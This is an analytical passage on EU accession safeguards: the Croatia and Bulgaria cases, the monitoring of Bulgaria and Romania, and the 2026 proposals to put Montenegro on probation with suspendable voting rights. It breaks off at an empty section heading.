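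The Commission proposed monitoring Croatia more closely and suspending its Schengen Facility, the EU money for preparing to join the Schengen area. Croatia had already received €40 million for 2013, so €80 million for 2014 was at stake, according to tportal's *EC initiates consultations on sanctions against Croatia* (2013).

Accounts differ on whether the Commission imposed these sanctions. Subotić writes that it did, after consulting the member states, and that it froze €120 million. But the Commission's memo of 18 September, reproduced in EU Reporter's *Commission takes action to ensure Croatia correctly implements the European Arrest Warrant*, calls the two measures a "proposed action" on which governments have ten working days to comment. The Commission's spokeswoman confirmed the same day that it had not taken a final decision. The memo could still give the impression that the sanctions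 had been imposed, because it announces the "activation" of the clause and lists the measures. Subotić's figure of €120 million also includes the €40 million that the Commission had already paid.

*Lex Perković* (Szpala 2013), from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, still described the sanctions as under consideration on 25 September. Croatia gave way that day. Agence Europe's *Zagreb gives in to Commission on arrest warrant* (2013) reported that the consultation was to stay open until 5 October and that the Commission would close it only once it was satisfied with the new law. The Commission had therefore started the procedure and proposed sanctions, but had imposed none when Croatia backed down. Croatia later removed the limit from its law, and there is no sign that the Commission ever adopted either measure.

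Subotić takes the case as evidence that safeguards can bring rapid compliance by attaching immediate legal and financial consequences to a breach. But the consequences were only threatened, and Croatia had already promised to change the law three weeks before the formal procedure began. The September agreement brought the date for the change forward from 15 July to 1 January, about six and a half months earlier than Croatia had promised in August. The safeguard may have contributed to the August promise too, since a Reuters report carried by VOA describes it as an effort to avoid sanctions. Croatia may also have wanted to avoid a long public quarrel with Germany.

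Until 1 December 2014, the EU treaties limited the Commission's enforcement powers over police and criminal-justice cooperation, according to EU Monitor. This probably ruled out an ordinary infringement case against Croatia in 2013, so the safeguard gave the Commission a power over the newest member that it lacked over older members.

The Commission has since used the ordinary infringement procedure against two of the 2004 entrants over the same EU legislation. It sent its first formal letter to Czechia in December 2020 and to Hungary in June 2021, but did not decide to take them to the Court of Justice until April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Arrest Warrant* (2026). Croatia backed down within three months of changing its law. This comparison makes the safeguard look somewhat more effective than it was, because Croatia had openly defied a commitment, whereas the Czech case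 concerns narrower matters, such as how a court hears a suspect before deciding on surrender.

### The 2004 entrants

The Commission does not appear to have used any of the three treaty-wide safeguards against the ten states that joined in 2004. Agence Europe called the Bulgarian decision the first use of such a clause against an applicant country, and in 2008 Novinite, a Bulgarian news site, called it the first against a member. The three-year period for using the safeguards against the 2004 entrants ran for four months after Bulgaria joined, but Subotić's review mentions no case from those months.

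There is likewise no known use of the general economic safeguard after 2004, though this is less certain because Subotić leaves that clause out of his analysis. Governments were willing in principle to ask for protection, as Spain showed in 2011 when it used the separate safeguard on workers.

One explanation for the lack of cases is that the clauses worked as a deterrent. A government that fixed its slaughterhouses to avoid a ban on its meat would not appear in the record of safeguards. Bulgaria and Croatia cannot be used to test this explanation, because deterrence had already failed in both, but they do show that a warning was sometimes not enough. Bulgaria did not meet the standard after an explicit threat, and Croatia's parliament passed its amendment when Article 39 was already in the accession treaty.

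Perhaps governments did not believe the threat. The Commission had never carried it out before December 2006, and the Acts did not specify the penalties. Croatia, however, had the Bulgarian precedent to go by. Its politicians may have expected the Commission to tolerate a limit that Austria, France and Italy already applied, or may have thought that protecting Perković was worth a quarrel.

It is also possible that the 2004 entrants gave the Commission little reason to act. The political scientist Ulrich Sedelmeier compared members' infringement records in *After Conditionality* (2008) and found that in their first four years the new members from central and eastern Europe complied better than almost all the old ones. Many scholars had expected otherwise, because these countries had already won the reward of membership. Sedelmeier attributed their good record partly to the capacity for passing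 EU laws that they had built up as candidates, and partly to their sensitivity to criticism.

Infringement records are an imperfect measure because they include only the breaches that the Commission discovers and decides to pursue. The Commission can more easily see that a government has not passed a law than that officials are ignoring one. The new members had also just adopted the whole acquis, while transitional periods excused them from some of the most expensive duties, such as treating all their waste water. Good early records also did not rule out the later disputes with Hungary and Poland over the rule of law.

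Deterrence could also explain good compliance. If the safeguards were responsible, compliance should have worsened once the period for invoking them ended in April 2007. The four years Sedelmeier studied include only one year after that date, which is too short for a fair test. But his findings weaken the idea that the Commission was ignoring widespread failures. Most likely, most of the new members' breaches were ordinary enough to handle through infringement proceedings, and deterrence perhaps played some part.

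### Why the two cases could be resolved

Bulgaria and Croatia had each broken a specific commitment, and in each case a single public body could fix the breach. Bulgaria needed a competent aviation authority, and Croatia needed to amend one law. Neither government had to give up power to comply, although some Croatian politicians may have cared about protecting Perković.

Outsiders could also check whether the problems had been fixed. EASA had a list of 45 airworthiness findings and could send inspectors to see whether Bulgaria had dealt with them. In Croatia's case, the Commission's lawyers only had to compare the new text with the EU rules. A government accused of intimidating judges is much harder to assess, because it can repeal an offending law while the judges remain afraid.

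The benefits at stake were easy to withdraw and restore. Bulgarian airlines could become Community carriers in September 2008 just as easily as in January 2007, and the Commission could have released Croatia's €80 million once Croatia had corrected its law. The Bulgarian measure also protected the other members while it lasted, by keeping the doubtful certificates out of their systems. Suspending Croatia's Schengen money would only have put pressure on its government, and would not in itself have given Germany the suspect it was seeking.

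These features may also explain why the Commission acted in these two cases and not in others. Success in two cases with narrow, visible faults is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard would work against a government determined to keep control of its courts.

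## Monitoring before and after entry

Monitoring shows whether a country is keeping its commitments, and a safeguard is one response if it isn't. For example, European inspectors found faults in Bulgaria's aviation authority, and the Commission then restricted the country's airlines. The EU has also monitored courts and anti-corruption work in its three newest members. Faults in these areas are harder to define, and penalties are harder to choose.

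### The postponement clause

When the EU finished negotiating with Bulgaria and Romania in 2004, both countries still had to carry out reforms they had promised. That June the EU proposed a clause that would let it delay their entry by a year and told them to expect tougher monitoring until they joined, according to EUobserver's *Possibility of year-long delay for future members*.

Bulgaria and Romania were due to join on 1 January 2007. Article 39 of the 2005 Act of Accession let the Council postpone either country's entry to 1 January 2008 if the Commission recommended it. The voting rule depended on the country and the type of shortcoming.

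| Country | Ground for delay | Council vote |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria or Romania | Clear evidence of a serious risk that the country would be "manifestly unprepared" in a number of important areas | Unanimity |
| Romania only | Serious shortcomings in one or more listed commitments, mainly on borders, courts and corruption | Qualified majority |
| Romania only | Serious shortcomings in competition policy, after a detailed assessment in autumn 2005 | Qualified majority |

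Failure to meet one commitment could be enough to delay Romania's entry, and no single government could block the delay. Bulgaria's entry could be delayed only if every government agreed that the country was clearly unready in several areas.

Romania faced the stricter rule because it had seemed less ready than Bulgaria when the talks ended. By May 2006 Bulgaria seemed less ready, and Noutcheva pointed out that the clause was harder to use against it. The European Commission's *Monitoring report on the state of preparedness for EU* (2006) found that Bulgaria had few tangible results against organised crime and very few prosecutions or convictions for high-level corruption.

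Noutcheva also doubted that a delay would achieve much. The clause was useful mainly as a threat, because courts take longer than a year to reform and the Act provided for only one postponement, so the country would have joined in January 2008 even if nothing had changed. A delay would also have damaged the EU's reputation, because the EU had publicly committed to a timetable.

In April 2006 Olli Rehn, the enlargement commissioner, discussed with members of the European Parliament whether to delay Bulgaria and Romania's accession. According to Agence Europe's *Commission to propose postponing Bulgaria and Romania's accession* (2006), the Commission would propose a delay only if there were "major problems" and would leave lesser failings to the safeguard clauses. In September the Commission still found weaknesses in both countries' courts and law enforcement, but both joined on time.

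The threat may have had some effect before then. The voting rule made the clause easier to invoke against Romania, whose government took what Noutcheva called brave last-minute steps against corruption, while Bulgaria's steps looked unconvincing. But Romania's government also seemed more willing to reform, so the contrast is weak evidence that the clause worked.

### Croatia's monitoring clause

Croatia's accession treaty itself provides for monitoring, in Article 36 of the Act of Accession, instead of including a postponement clause. Łazowski (2012), in *European Union Do Not Worry, Croatia Is Behind You*, explains that Article 36 applied from the day of signature, almost nineteen months before entry. He attributes the EU's stricter approach to its disappointing experience with Bulgaria and Romania.

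The Commission had to monitor every commitment Croatia made in the negotiations. An annex listed ten commitments on courts and fundamental rights, including better handling of war-crimes cases, convincing results against corruption, protection of minorities and the return of refugees. The Commission tracked progress in monitoring tables, held regular talks with the government and organised peer missions, in which outside experts assessed the country's work. It could send early-warning letters, and it had to report every six months until Croatia joined.

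If Croatia fell short, the Council could take "all appropriate measures" by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission. The Act did not specify these measures or say whether they could continue after entry. Łazowski thought one could only make an educated guess about the second point. He saw little reason for the EU to keep such a political tool once Croatia was a member, since safeguard clauses and infringement proceedings would then be available.

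The Commission's reports led to further work. In April 2012 the Commission identified a limited number of unfinished reforms, and two revised action plans followed in May. In October it named eight negotiating chapters that needed more effort, including competition, the courts and border management. Its final report, in spring 2013, found that Croatia had completed ten remaining priority actions. Subotić concludes that the monitoring clause played a decisive role in Croatia's last steps towards membership.

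That probably gives the clause too much credit, because the member states were still ratifying the treaty. Only half had done so by November 2012, and several had chosen to wait because they doubted that Croatia met the conditions. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany studied the Commission's reports closely before they ratified. Any member state could have kept Croatia out by refusing to ratify, which would have been far worse for Croatia than an unspecified Council measure. There is no sign that the Council ever adopted such a measure.

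The reports therefore mattered largely because national parliaments could act on them. Every member state had ratified the accession treaty by 28 June 2013, so this leverage was gone when Croatia's parliament limited the use of the European Arrest Warrant that day, three days before entry.

### The Cooperation and Verification Mechanism

Bulgaria and Romania joined with their judicial reforms unfinished, so the Commission continued to monitor them after entry. On 13 December 2006 it adopted two almost identical decisions, *2006/929/EC* for Bulgaria and *2006/928/EC* for Romania. The decisions took effect on the day the countries joined and created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM).

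The Commission based both decisions on Articles 37 and 38 of the 2005 Act, which contain the internal-market and justice safeguards. It reasoned that the single market and judicial cooperation depend on trust that every member's officials and courts respect the law, and that weak courts endanger this trust. In its first report on Bulgaria, the European Commission (2007) described the CVM as a way to reassure Bulgarians as well as the other member states.

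Bulgaria had six benchmarks and Romania four. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Bulgaria | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Remove any ambiguity about the independence and accountability of the courts | None |
| Court procedure | Adopt a new judicial system act and civil procedure code, and report on their effects | Make the process more transparent and efficient, strengthen the council that oversees judges and prosecutors, and monitor the new procedure codes |
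| Judicial reform | Continue it, and publish an evaluation every year | None |
| Officials' assets and interests | Report on the publication of senior officials' assets | Set up an integrity agency that can issue binding decisions |
| High-level corruption | Investigate it without political bias, and report on the results | Continue to investigate it without political bias |
| Other corruption | Act against it, particularly at the borders and in local government | Act against it, particularly in local government |
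| Organised crime | Carry out a strategy that includes confiscating criminals' assets, and report on cases | None |

Some of these tasks had a clear end, such as amending Bulgaria's constitution or setting up an integrity agency in Romania. Within a year, the Commission considered that Bulgaria had largely met the constitutional requirement. But several benchmarks required a government to "continue" something or to "take further measures", and set no number of investigations or convictions that would be enough. The Commission was to repeal each decision once the country had satisfactorily fulfilled all its benchmarks, so the length of the monitoring depended on the Commission's judgement.

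Each country had to report by 31 March every year. The Commission was to publish its first findings in June 2007 and further findings at least every six months, and it could send experts at any time. Six months soon proved too short an interval, and the European Commission's *On Progress in Romania under the Co-operation and Verification Mechanism* (2008) gives only a factual update because Romania had not had enough time since the June report to fix its shortcomings. The Commission later reported less often, assessing Romania four times between late 2017 and June 2021.

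### The threatened penalty

The four articles of each decision deal with reporting and contain no penalty. The preamble, however, states that if a country failed to meet its benchmarks, the Commission could apply the safeguards in Articles 37 and 38, for instance by releasing other members from the obligation to execute its arrest warrants.

There is no record that the Commission ever took this measure. It was poorly suited to the problem, since it would have hampered Romanian prosecutors and had no effect at home on a corrupt minister. Using it only months after the two countries joined could also have made the Commission look as if it had misjudged them.

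The threat also expired before the monitoring ended. On the Act's wording, no new suspension of arrest warrants was possible after the end of 2009, when the three-year window for safeguards closed. The CVM could continue because the Commission had adopted it within that window, and the monitoring went on for more than thirteen years without the penalty that was supposed to support it.

Other pressures remained. Noutcheva had expected that a government would dislike being singled out from its first day as a member, that its opponents at home would use the criticism against it, and that investors would notice a bad report on the courts.

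### What happened in Romania

The European Commission's reports show a decade of progress in Romania, then a reversal and a recovery. *Commission Decision (EU) repealing Decision 2006/928/EC* (2023) describes the sequence from January 2017, when the Commission decided that Romania had made enough progress for the Commission to plan an end to the CVM. It replaced the four loosely worded benchmarks with twelve recommendations. Monitoring would end if Romania carried these out and did not clearly reverse course. Many of the recommendations were meant to make the reforms last after monitoring ended.

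Romania did backtrack on its reforms. In reports from late 2017 to 2019, the Commission found that new measures had reopened questions it had considered settled, and in November 2018 it added eight recommendations. By June 2021 Romania had resumed its reforms. In November 2022 the Commission found that the country had met all four benchmarks and all twenty recommendations. It cited new laws on the careers and liability of judges and prosecutors, and a good record of investigating and punishing high-level corruption. The government completed a few remaining commitments, including a revision of its criminal codes, in June 2023.

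Romanian courts had become able to punish powerful people. They sent Adrian Năstase, a former prime minister, to prison in 2012 and Liviu Dragnea, the leader of the governing party, in 2019. Dragnea was jailed during the backtracking, which suggests that prosecutors and judges had gained some independence from the government.

It is much harder to say how much of this the CVM caused. The Commission based its findings on Romania's own reports, its contacts with the authorities, and information from civil society and other observers. These sources are a reasonable basis for judging whether a country has improved, but they cannot show what it would have done without monitoring. The Commission was also assessing a mechanism it had designed and was running.

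The reversal shows a clearer limit of monitoring, since the reports recorded the backtracking but did not prevent it. It began within a year of the Commission's plan for closing the CVM, while the monitoring was still in force and even though the plan expressly depended on continued progress. But keeping the CVM open let the Commission respond with new recommendations almost twelve years after entry, long after it had lost the power to adopt new safeguards.

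### What happened in Bulgaria

Bulgaria started with more benchmarks than Romania and, in 2006, had a less convincing government, yet the Commission stopped reporting on Bulgaria first. In its last report on the country, in 2019, the Commission concluded that Bulgaria had satisfactorily fulfilled every benchmark, although it still had specific commitments to carry out. The CVM remained formally open until 2023. The European Commission's *Commission closes the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) for Bulgaria and Romania* explains that work on the two countries' remaining commitments ended only in June of that year.

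After the Commission had declared itself satisfied, the Dutch government still cited the CVM as one of its reasons for vetoing Bulgaria's entry to Schengen, according to BNT's *European Commission formally closes the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria* (2023).

Most independent judgements of the CVM as a whole have been unfavourable. Łazowski wrote in 2012 that it was "not a success story" and was far from ending. In a study from the same year, cited by Subotić, the political scientists Milada Anna Vachudova and Aneta Spendzharova called the available penalties "relatively inconsequential". Subotić finds that the EU could change behaviour quickly when a breach was specific, as with Bulgarian aviation and the Croatian arrest warrant, but that the CVM could not do so on its own when the faults were severe and widespread.

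He also, less convincingly, treats the CVM's long life as evidence of failure. Benchmarks without a clear end would have taken a long time to close under any government, and Romania's reversal added several years. The comparison between the two countries is also hard to interpret. Both had the same reporting rules and faced the same weak threat, so differences in their reforms must come largely from other causes, most obviously domestic politics. The CVM could still have had an effect in both countries.

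### Schengen entry as a reward for judicial reform

In December 2010 France and Germany applied stronger pressure by declaring in a joint letter that Bulgaria and Romania should not enter Schengen until there were positive developments in the two countries. This tied a valuable benefit to reforms that the Commission was monitoring under the CVM, although the Commission repeatedly said that the technical requirements for Schengen and the CVM benchmarks were unrelated.

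Vachudova and Spendzharova thought the link gave governing parties in both countries a significantly stronger incentive to reform. This is plausible, because open borders matter to ordinary voters and hauliers, whereas few people read Commission reports. A veto on Schengen entry also had no three-year limit. The link restored some outside pressure for reform a year after the Commission had lost the power to adopt new safeguards.

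Later events make the incentive look weaker. Romania backtracked from 2017 to 2019, while Schengen entry was still at stake. By then it had been waiting for years, and its politicians may have doubted, with good reason, that reform would bring entry. In November 2022 the Commission announced that Romania had met every benchmark, but in December Austria blocked its entry over irregular migration, an objection that no improvement in the Romanian courts could have answered.

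The link also left the older members open to the charge that they had changed the agreed terms. The 2005 Act required an inspection and a unanimous vote but did not make judicial reform a separate condition. Bulgaria and Romania faced that condition only after they had passed the test they accepted when they signed.

The Dutch and other sceptical governments had a legal answer, since the Act required their consent and did not limit their reasons for refusing it. They also had a practical answer, because a border guard who takes bribes can let anyone into the whole Schengen area, and one of Bulgaria's benchmarks mentioned corruption at the borders. But this argument applies to only a small part of the CVM. It is difficult to see why the rules for disciplining judges, for instance, should determine whether passport checks at the Danube are lifted.

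Subotić regards the Schengen veto as a makeshift correction for a mechanism that was too weak. He would put stronger safeguards into the accession treaty so that governments would not need to block an unrelated benefit later. New members would then at least know the full terms before they signed.

### The binding force of the benchmarks

For most of the CVM's life, it was unclear whether its benchmarks were legally binding or only political advice. The question reached the Court of Justice because of changes Romania made during its backtracking. Among other things, the government had created a special section of the prosecution service to investigate judges and prosecutors, which critics feared would intimidate them. An association of Romanian judges and others challenged these measures in national courts, which asked the Court of Justice whether the CVM decision prohibited them.

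The Court ruled on 18 May 2021, in Case C-83/19 and five joined cases, that the decision was binding in its entirety for as long as it remained in force, so Romania had a legal duty to work towards the benchmarks. The recommendations in the Commission's reports had a weaker status. Romania had to take due account of them and avoid adopting measures that could undermine the recommended results, under the general duty of members to cooperate in good faith with the EU.

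The Court said that a body like the special section was permissible only if the sound administration of justice objectively required it and there were guarantees against its use as an instrument of political control. It left Romanian judges to apply this test rather than abolishing the section itself. It added that any national judge had to be free to disregard a Romanian law that conflicted with the decision, even if Romania's constitutional court interpreted the constitution as forbidding this.

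Romania's Constitutional Court resisted in June 2021, ruling that the benchmarks imposed duties on the country's political authorities and gave ordinary judges no power to set laws aside. The Court of Justice repeated its position in December and ruled that judges must not face disciplinary action for following it. Romania's parliament abolished the special section in March 2022.

The ruling gave the CVM a means of enforcement that did not depend on the Commission or the other governments. A Romanian judge could apply the benchmarks in an ordinary case, and no foreign ally of the government could veto the result. But this worked only where judges were independent enough to use the power and the case depended on a particular law. A judge could not order prosecutors to pursue corruption cases more vigorously in general. The ruling also came fourteen years after entry, when the CVM had little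 more than two years left.

On 15 September 2023 the Commission adopted decisions closing the CVM for both countries. Bulgaria's CVM ceased to apply on 7 October, according to EU Monitor's *Decision 2006/929*. The Commission now monitors both countries' courts and anti-corruption work through its annual rule-of-law report, which covers every member state and has included recommendations since 2022.

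## Probation with possible loss of voting rights

When the Commission closed the CVM in September 2023, no accession treaty had included a safeguard under which a new member could lose its voting rights. The Commission proposed such a safeguard in October 2026, and Montenegro's treaty may be the first to contain it.

The Commission had signalled the change a year earlier, in a communication of November 2025 (available from the Council of the EU). It wrote that future accession treaties would need stronger safeguards against backsliding and would have to require new members to make their record on the rule of law irreversible. In February 2026 Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, said that new members that respected the rules would not even notice the safeguards. But she said the safeguards "must bite hard" if a country went backwards on fundamentals such as the rule of law (European Western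 Balkans, 2026).

France, Germany and the Netherlands feared that a new member might change its government and then block EU policies, according to a Politico article that European Western Balkans (2026) summarised in August. They were thinking of Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government had weakened the courts at home and used its veto to hold up common EU decisions on foreign policy and money. These were two separate reasons to worry, since a government can do either without the other.

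### Three designs for a vote on probation

The EU could withhold a new member's vote, or only its veto, from the first day. Montenegro's prime minister, Milojko Spajić, says Brussels initially had the idea of withholding the veto, and he counts it as a success that Brussels has dropped it, Vesti.bg reports. Losing only the veto would be a much smaller loss than losing the vote. Montenegro could still vote on everything the Council decides by qualified majority, which includes most EU legislation, but it could not block the remaining decisions alone.

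A new member could instead keep its veto and promise not to use it for certain purposes. The Commission suggested this in October 2026. Its press release, quoted by Interfax-Ukraine, says that a new member could commit for a limited period "not to block future enlargements because of bilateral disputes". Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes Internal Reforms For EU Enlargement* describes this as a ban, under which Montenegro could not hold up Albania's accession to extract concessions. The Commission's wording is softer and covers only bilateral disputes. Montenegro could still oppose Albania's entry over the state of Albania's courts, and a government whose real objection was a border dispute might well cite the courts instead.

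Montenegro has reason to see the value of such a promise. Croatia has raised eight issues with it, and Montenegro's government says it has resolved two of them, according to Report's *Montenegro targets EU accession treaty in summer 2027* (2026). The two countries also disagree about their border around the Prevlaka peninsula. Montenegro's president, Jakov Milatović, wants an international court or arbitrator to settle the dispute if talks fail, as Croatia and Slovenia agreed to do before Croatia joined. The promise would bind Montenegro in its dealings with later candidates, but not Croatia, which is already a member.

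The Commission's main proposal gives the new member a full vote from the first day and lets the EU suspend that vote after a serious breach. The table compares the three designs in two invented cases. In one, Montenegro keeps its courts independent but vetoes EU sanctions against a third country to protect its tourist trade. In the other, Montenegro's government takes control of the courts but votes with the majority on everything.

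| Design | Proposed by | Veto on sanctions, independent courts | Captured courts, cooperative votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto withheld from the first day | Brussels, according to Spajić; since dropped | The sanctions pass | No effect |
| Promise not to veto | The Commission, for enlargement only | No effect | No effect |
| Full vote that the EU can suspend | The Commission | Suspension only if the veto itself counts as a serious breach | Suspension possible |

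Withholding the veto therefore addresses obstruction, while a suspendable vote mainly addresses backsliding at home. The Commission's design could also cover obstruction, depending on how the treaty defines a breach.

### The Commission's package of 6 October 2026

The Commission calls its new clause the institutional safeguard. According to the press release, it would address "serious breaches of Article 2 TEU values and the principle of sincere cooperation". Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) lists human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. Sincere cooperation, under Article 4, requires members to help carry out the EU's tasks and to avoid anything that could endanger its objectives. Read strictly, this wording could require a breach of both, but press accounts treat them as separate grounds.

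The Commission would reserve the loss of the vote for the most serious cases. According to Mondaq, the EU could also suspend a new member's budget funds, though it can already withhold money from any member, as it did from Hungary. The power would last for the first fifteen years of membership, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members*. It would not need the unanimous finding that Article 7 requires.

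The Commission also wants to "significantly" extend the three-year period for using the older safeguards on the economy, the internal market and judicial cooperation. Mondaq still gives three years for the new sectoral safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's wording.

Future treaties could also contain new transitional periods. The Commission lists workers, services, agriculture, sensitive products, funding and participation in common systems as possible subjects. These would affect Ukraine most. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* reports that the Commission would "significantly limit" both financial support for Ukrainian farming and market access for sensitive farm products. By contrast, Polish farmers in 2004 had to wait for their full payments but could sell throughout the single market.

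Before entry, the Commission would check whether the acceding country was keeping its commitments and would report regularly to Parliament and the Council. It could propose corrective measures and, as a last resort, delaying the country's entry, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană vrea să monitorizeze Muntenegru încă 10 ani după ce aderă*. This combines the monitoring used for Croatia with the power the EU had to postpone the entry of Bulgaria and Romania.

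The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) notes that the proposal has no legal force yet, and all 27 governments would have to approve the terms. When the heads of government discussed enlargement on 15 October, their conclusions showed no sign of a new approach, even towards Montenegro, according to The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026).

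The Commission also proposed a remedy for obstruction that would treat old and new members alike. The EU treaties contain "passerelle" clauses, which let governments move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority without rewriting the treaties. The Commission wants to use them for sanctions, tax fraud and energy taxes. It would also let governments decide intermediate steps in accession talks by qualified majority. Montenegro would then have fewer vetoes, as would Germany and every other member. Mondaq reports that governments remain reluctant to give up their vetoes over foreign policy, and moving a subject to majority voting requires their unanimous agreement. Probation is attractive to existing members because only the newcomer risks losing voting rights.

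### The talks on Montenegro's treaty

In May 2026 the Council set up a working group to draft Montenegro's accession treaty, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents financial package for Montenegro's EU accession*. The safeguards belong in what negotiators call chapter 35, separate from the 33 chapters on EU law. Montenegro was closing those 33 chapters quickly, with 16 closed by June and 25 by 25 November, so disagreement among the existing members risked holding up the treaty.

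In late October, governments were divided over both the fifteen-year probation and the suspension of votes, according to Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards for newcomers* (2026). The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (2026) reports that the governments' ambassadors to the EU were discussing whether the Commission's proposal was even a "credible basis" for the talks.

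France, Germany and the Netherlands wanted stricter safeguards. Italy and Austria belong to the Friends of the Western Balkans, along with Croatia, Czechia, Greece, Slovakia and Slovenia, according to Mediafax. Italy and its allies argued that fifteen years could hardly count as temporary. They also opposed triggering a suspension by reversed qualified majority, under which a Commission proposal takes effect unless a qualified majority votes against it. They thought this gave the Commission too much power.

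Ireland, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2026, offered a compromise in mid-November. It cut the probation to ten years, with a possible five-year extension, and replaced the reversed qualified majority with an ordinary one. The ambassadors broadly supported it. The following week the Commission presented its first draft of the treaty text, which kept only part of the compromise.

| | Commission, 6 October | Ireland, mid-November | Commission's treaty draft, late November |
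|---|---|---|---|
| Length of probation | 15 years | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 10 years, plus up to 5 |
| Vote to activate the safeguard | Reversed qualified majority | Qualified majority | Reversed qualified majority |
| Monitoring after entry | None | Not included, but left open | Included |

France, Germany and the Netherlands had asked for monitoring after entry. The draft justifies this monitoring by how long some safeguards would remain available, according to Digi24's *Muntenegru ar putea sta zece ani „în probe” după aderarea la UE*. The Friends of the Western Balkans replied that the EU already monitors every member through the annual rule-of-law report and infringement proceedings. They asked which subjects would need extra attention and how the Commission would avoid doing the same work twice.

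The EU could not fairly suspend a country's voting rights without a record of what its government had done. The CVM was weakened because its safeguard expired more than thirteen years before the monitoring ended, and the EU would avoid that mistake by making both last equally long. But a separate report on Montenegro would add little to the rule-of-law report unless it covered promises that only Montenegro had made.

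The return of the reversed qualified majority caused more trouble. Antena 3 reports that an EU diplomat told Euronews the Commission's draft might not have helped and that governments could get stuck in irreconcilable positions. The task of finding another compromise went back to Ireland.

Montenegro's government has been calm in public. Spajić says his country has no reason to worry because it is committed to European values. Maida Gorčević, the minister for European affairs, calls the clauses a guarantee of stability and says they will not upset the plan to finish the talks by the end of 2026. In private, according to Vesti.bg, Montenegrin officials have been asking friendly governments to get criteria that are as clear and objective as possible. That makes sense because Montenegro cannot negotiate the text and does not want to lose its entry date over it.

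In Montenegro, the opposition and some civil-society groups object that earlier entrants such as Slovenia and Croatia faced nothing similar. Marjan Šarec, who follows Montenegro for the European Parliament, thinks probation is unfair to a country that has made so much progress. On 25 November Milatović said he saw no problem with ten-year safeguards, provided Montenegro had the same rights and duties as other members.

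Milatović was more wary about the vote a week later, in Euronews' *EU voting limits could open Pandora's box, Montenegro president says* (2026). According to Calea Europeană, he argued that if new members had different voting rights, people would start asking the same questions about existing members. By 2 December, there was still no sign of an agreement on the trigger. Milatović hoped to close the last eight chapters before the end of the month.

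Governments have also not decided whether the clause will apply only to Montenegro. The Commission proposed a common framework for all future treaties, but Sözcü's *Avrupa Birliği kuralları değiştirdi* describes this as an open question for the technical talks. The answer may matter more for Ukraine, which has a far larger population and is still years away from a treaty, than for Montenegro.

### How many governments would have to agree

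With Montenegro, the EU would have 28 members, 27 of which could vote if Montenegro were the accused. If the treaty uses the Council's normal thresholds and leaves the accused state out of the count, a qualified majority would require 55% of those 27, rounded up to fifteen states, and they must represent 65% of the population. If the count included the accused state, the majority would require sixteen states.

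| Rule | To suspend the vote | To prevent suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 27 states in favour, or some abstaining and none against | One state votes against |
| Qualified majority | 15 states with 65% of the population vote in favour | 13 states of any size, or at least four with more than 35% of the population, vote against or abstain |
| Reversed qualified majority | The Commission proposes it; no state has to vote in favour | 15 states with 65% of the population vote against |

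The rules differ most when many governments prefer not to take sides. Suppose the Commission proposes to suspend Montenegro's vote, and ten states vote in favour, nine vote against and eight abstain. Under unanimity, the proposal fails because nine states oppose it. It also fails under an ordinary qualified majority, because it has ten of the fifteen votes it needs. Under a reversed qualified majority, the suspension takes effect because only nine states voted against it.

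An abstention therefore helps the accused state under an ordinary qualified majority but hurts it under a reversed one. Supporters of the Commission's rule can argue that governments dislike condemning a partner in public, so a clause that requires fifteen of them to do it might never be used. Opponents can answer that a country should not lose its vote because most of the others abstained.

The population threshold makes the Commission's rule even stronger. Germany, France and the Netherlands together have about 38% of the EU's population. With any fourth state, they could keep a suspension in force even if the other 23 voted against it, because those 23 would represent less than 65% of the population. This is an extreme case, and the Commission would be very unlikely to make the proposal if 23 governments opposed it, but it explains why smaller states might worry.

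The seven Friends of the Western Balkans could not by themselves protect Montenegro from suspension under either majority rule. They have roughly 100 million inhabitants, or 22% of the EU's population. Under Ireland's rule, they could block a suspension with six more states, or with Spain and Portugal, which would bring the group's share of the population just past 35%. Under the Commission's rule, they would need at least eight more states and a combined population almost three times their own.

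Ireland's compromise would remove the main weakness of Article 7, because one or two friendly governments could no longer protect an offender. Going further, to a reversed qualified majority, would mainly overcome the reluctance of governments that prefer to abstain. That would probably not justify a long dispute over the treaty, especially since the accused government could easily attack a suspension at home if fewer than fifteen governments had openly supported it.

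### Can anyone judge sincere cooperation?

Governments are also arguing over the grounds for suspension. Some insist that the treaty must cover breaches of sincere cooperation. Others, according to Vesti.bg, think the principle is too broad and open to subjective readings, and fear that it could be used to pressure small states that defend their own interests. Sözcü says the safeguard covers new members that block EU decisions, but the Commission's press release does not mention blocking.

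Courts can rule on sincere cooperation, as the Court of Justice did in 2021 when it relied on the principle to decide how far Romania had to respect the Commission's recommendations on the Romanian courts. But that case concerned specific laws and written benchmarks. How easily anyone could judge a breach by Montenegro would depend on what Montenegro had done.

If Montenegro refused for two years to carry out a Court of Justice judgment against it, or if its officials passed confidential Council papers to a foreign government, someone could check either against documents, and Montenegro's motives would hardly matter.

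A veto is much harder to assess. The treaties let each government vote no on certain subjects without proving that its reasons are good. If Montenegro vetoed one set of sanctions and explained that they would damage its economy, it would be using the veto for its ordinary purpose. If it blocked six unrelated decisions and dropped every objection on the day it received more money, the pattern would suggest bad faith. Yet older members also use their vetoes for national ends, as Bulgaria did with North Macedonia and Austria with Romania's entry to Schengen.

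The draft could avoid much of this difficulty by listing the conduct that counts, such as refusing to carry out a final judgment, disclosing confidential papers or breaking a written promise in the accession treaty. Montenegro could then be penalised for breaking its promise not to block later candidates over bilateral disputes. A closed list would miss some kinds of obstruction, including the broad use of the veto that originally worried the older members. But it would give Montenegro the objective criteria it wants and let other governments show which rule Montenegro had broken.

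### Would the windows have covered Hungary and Poland?

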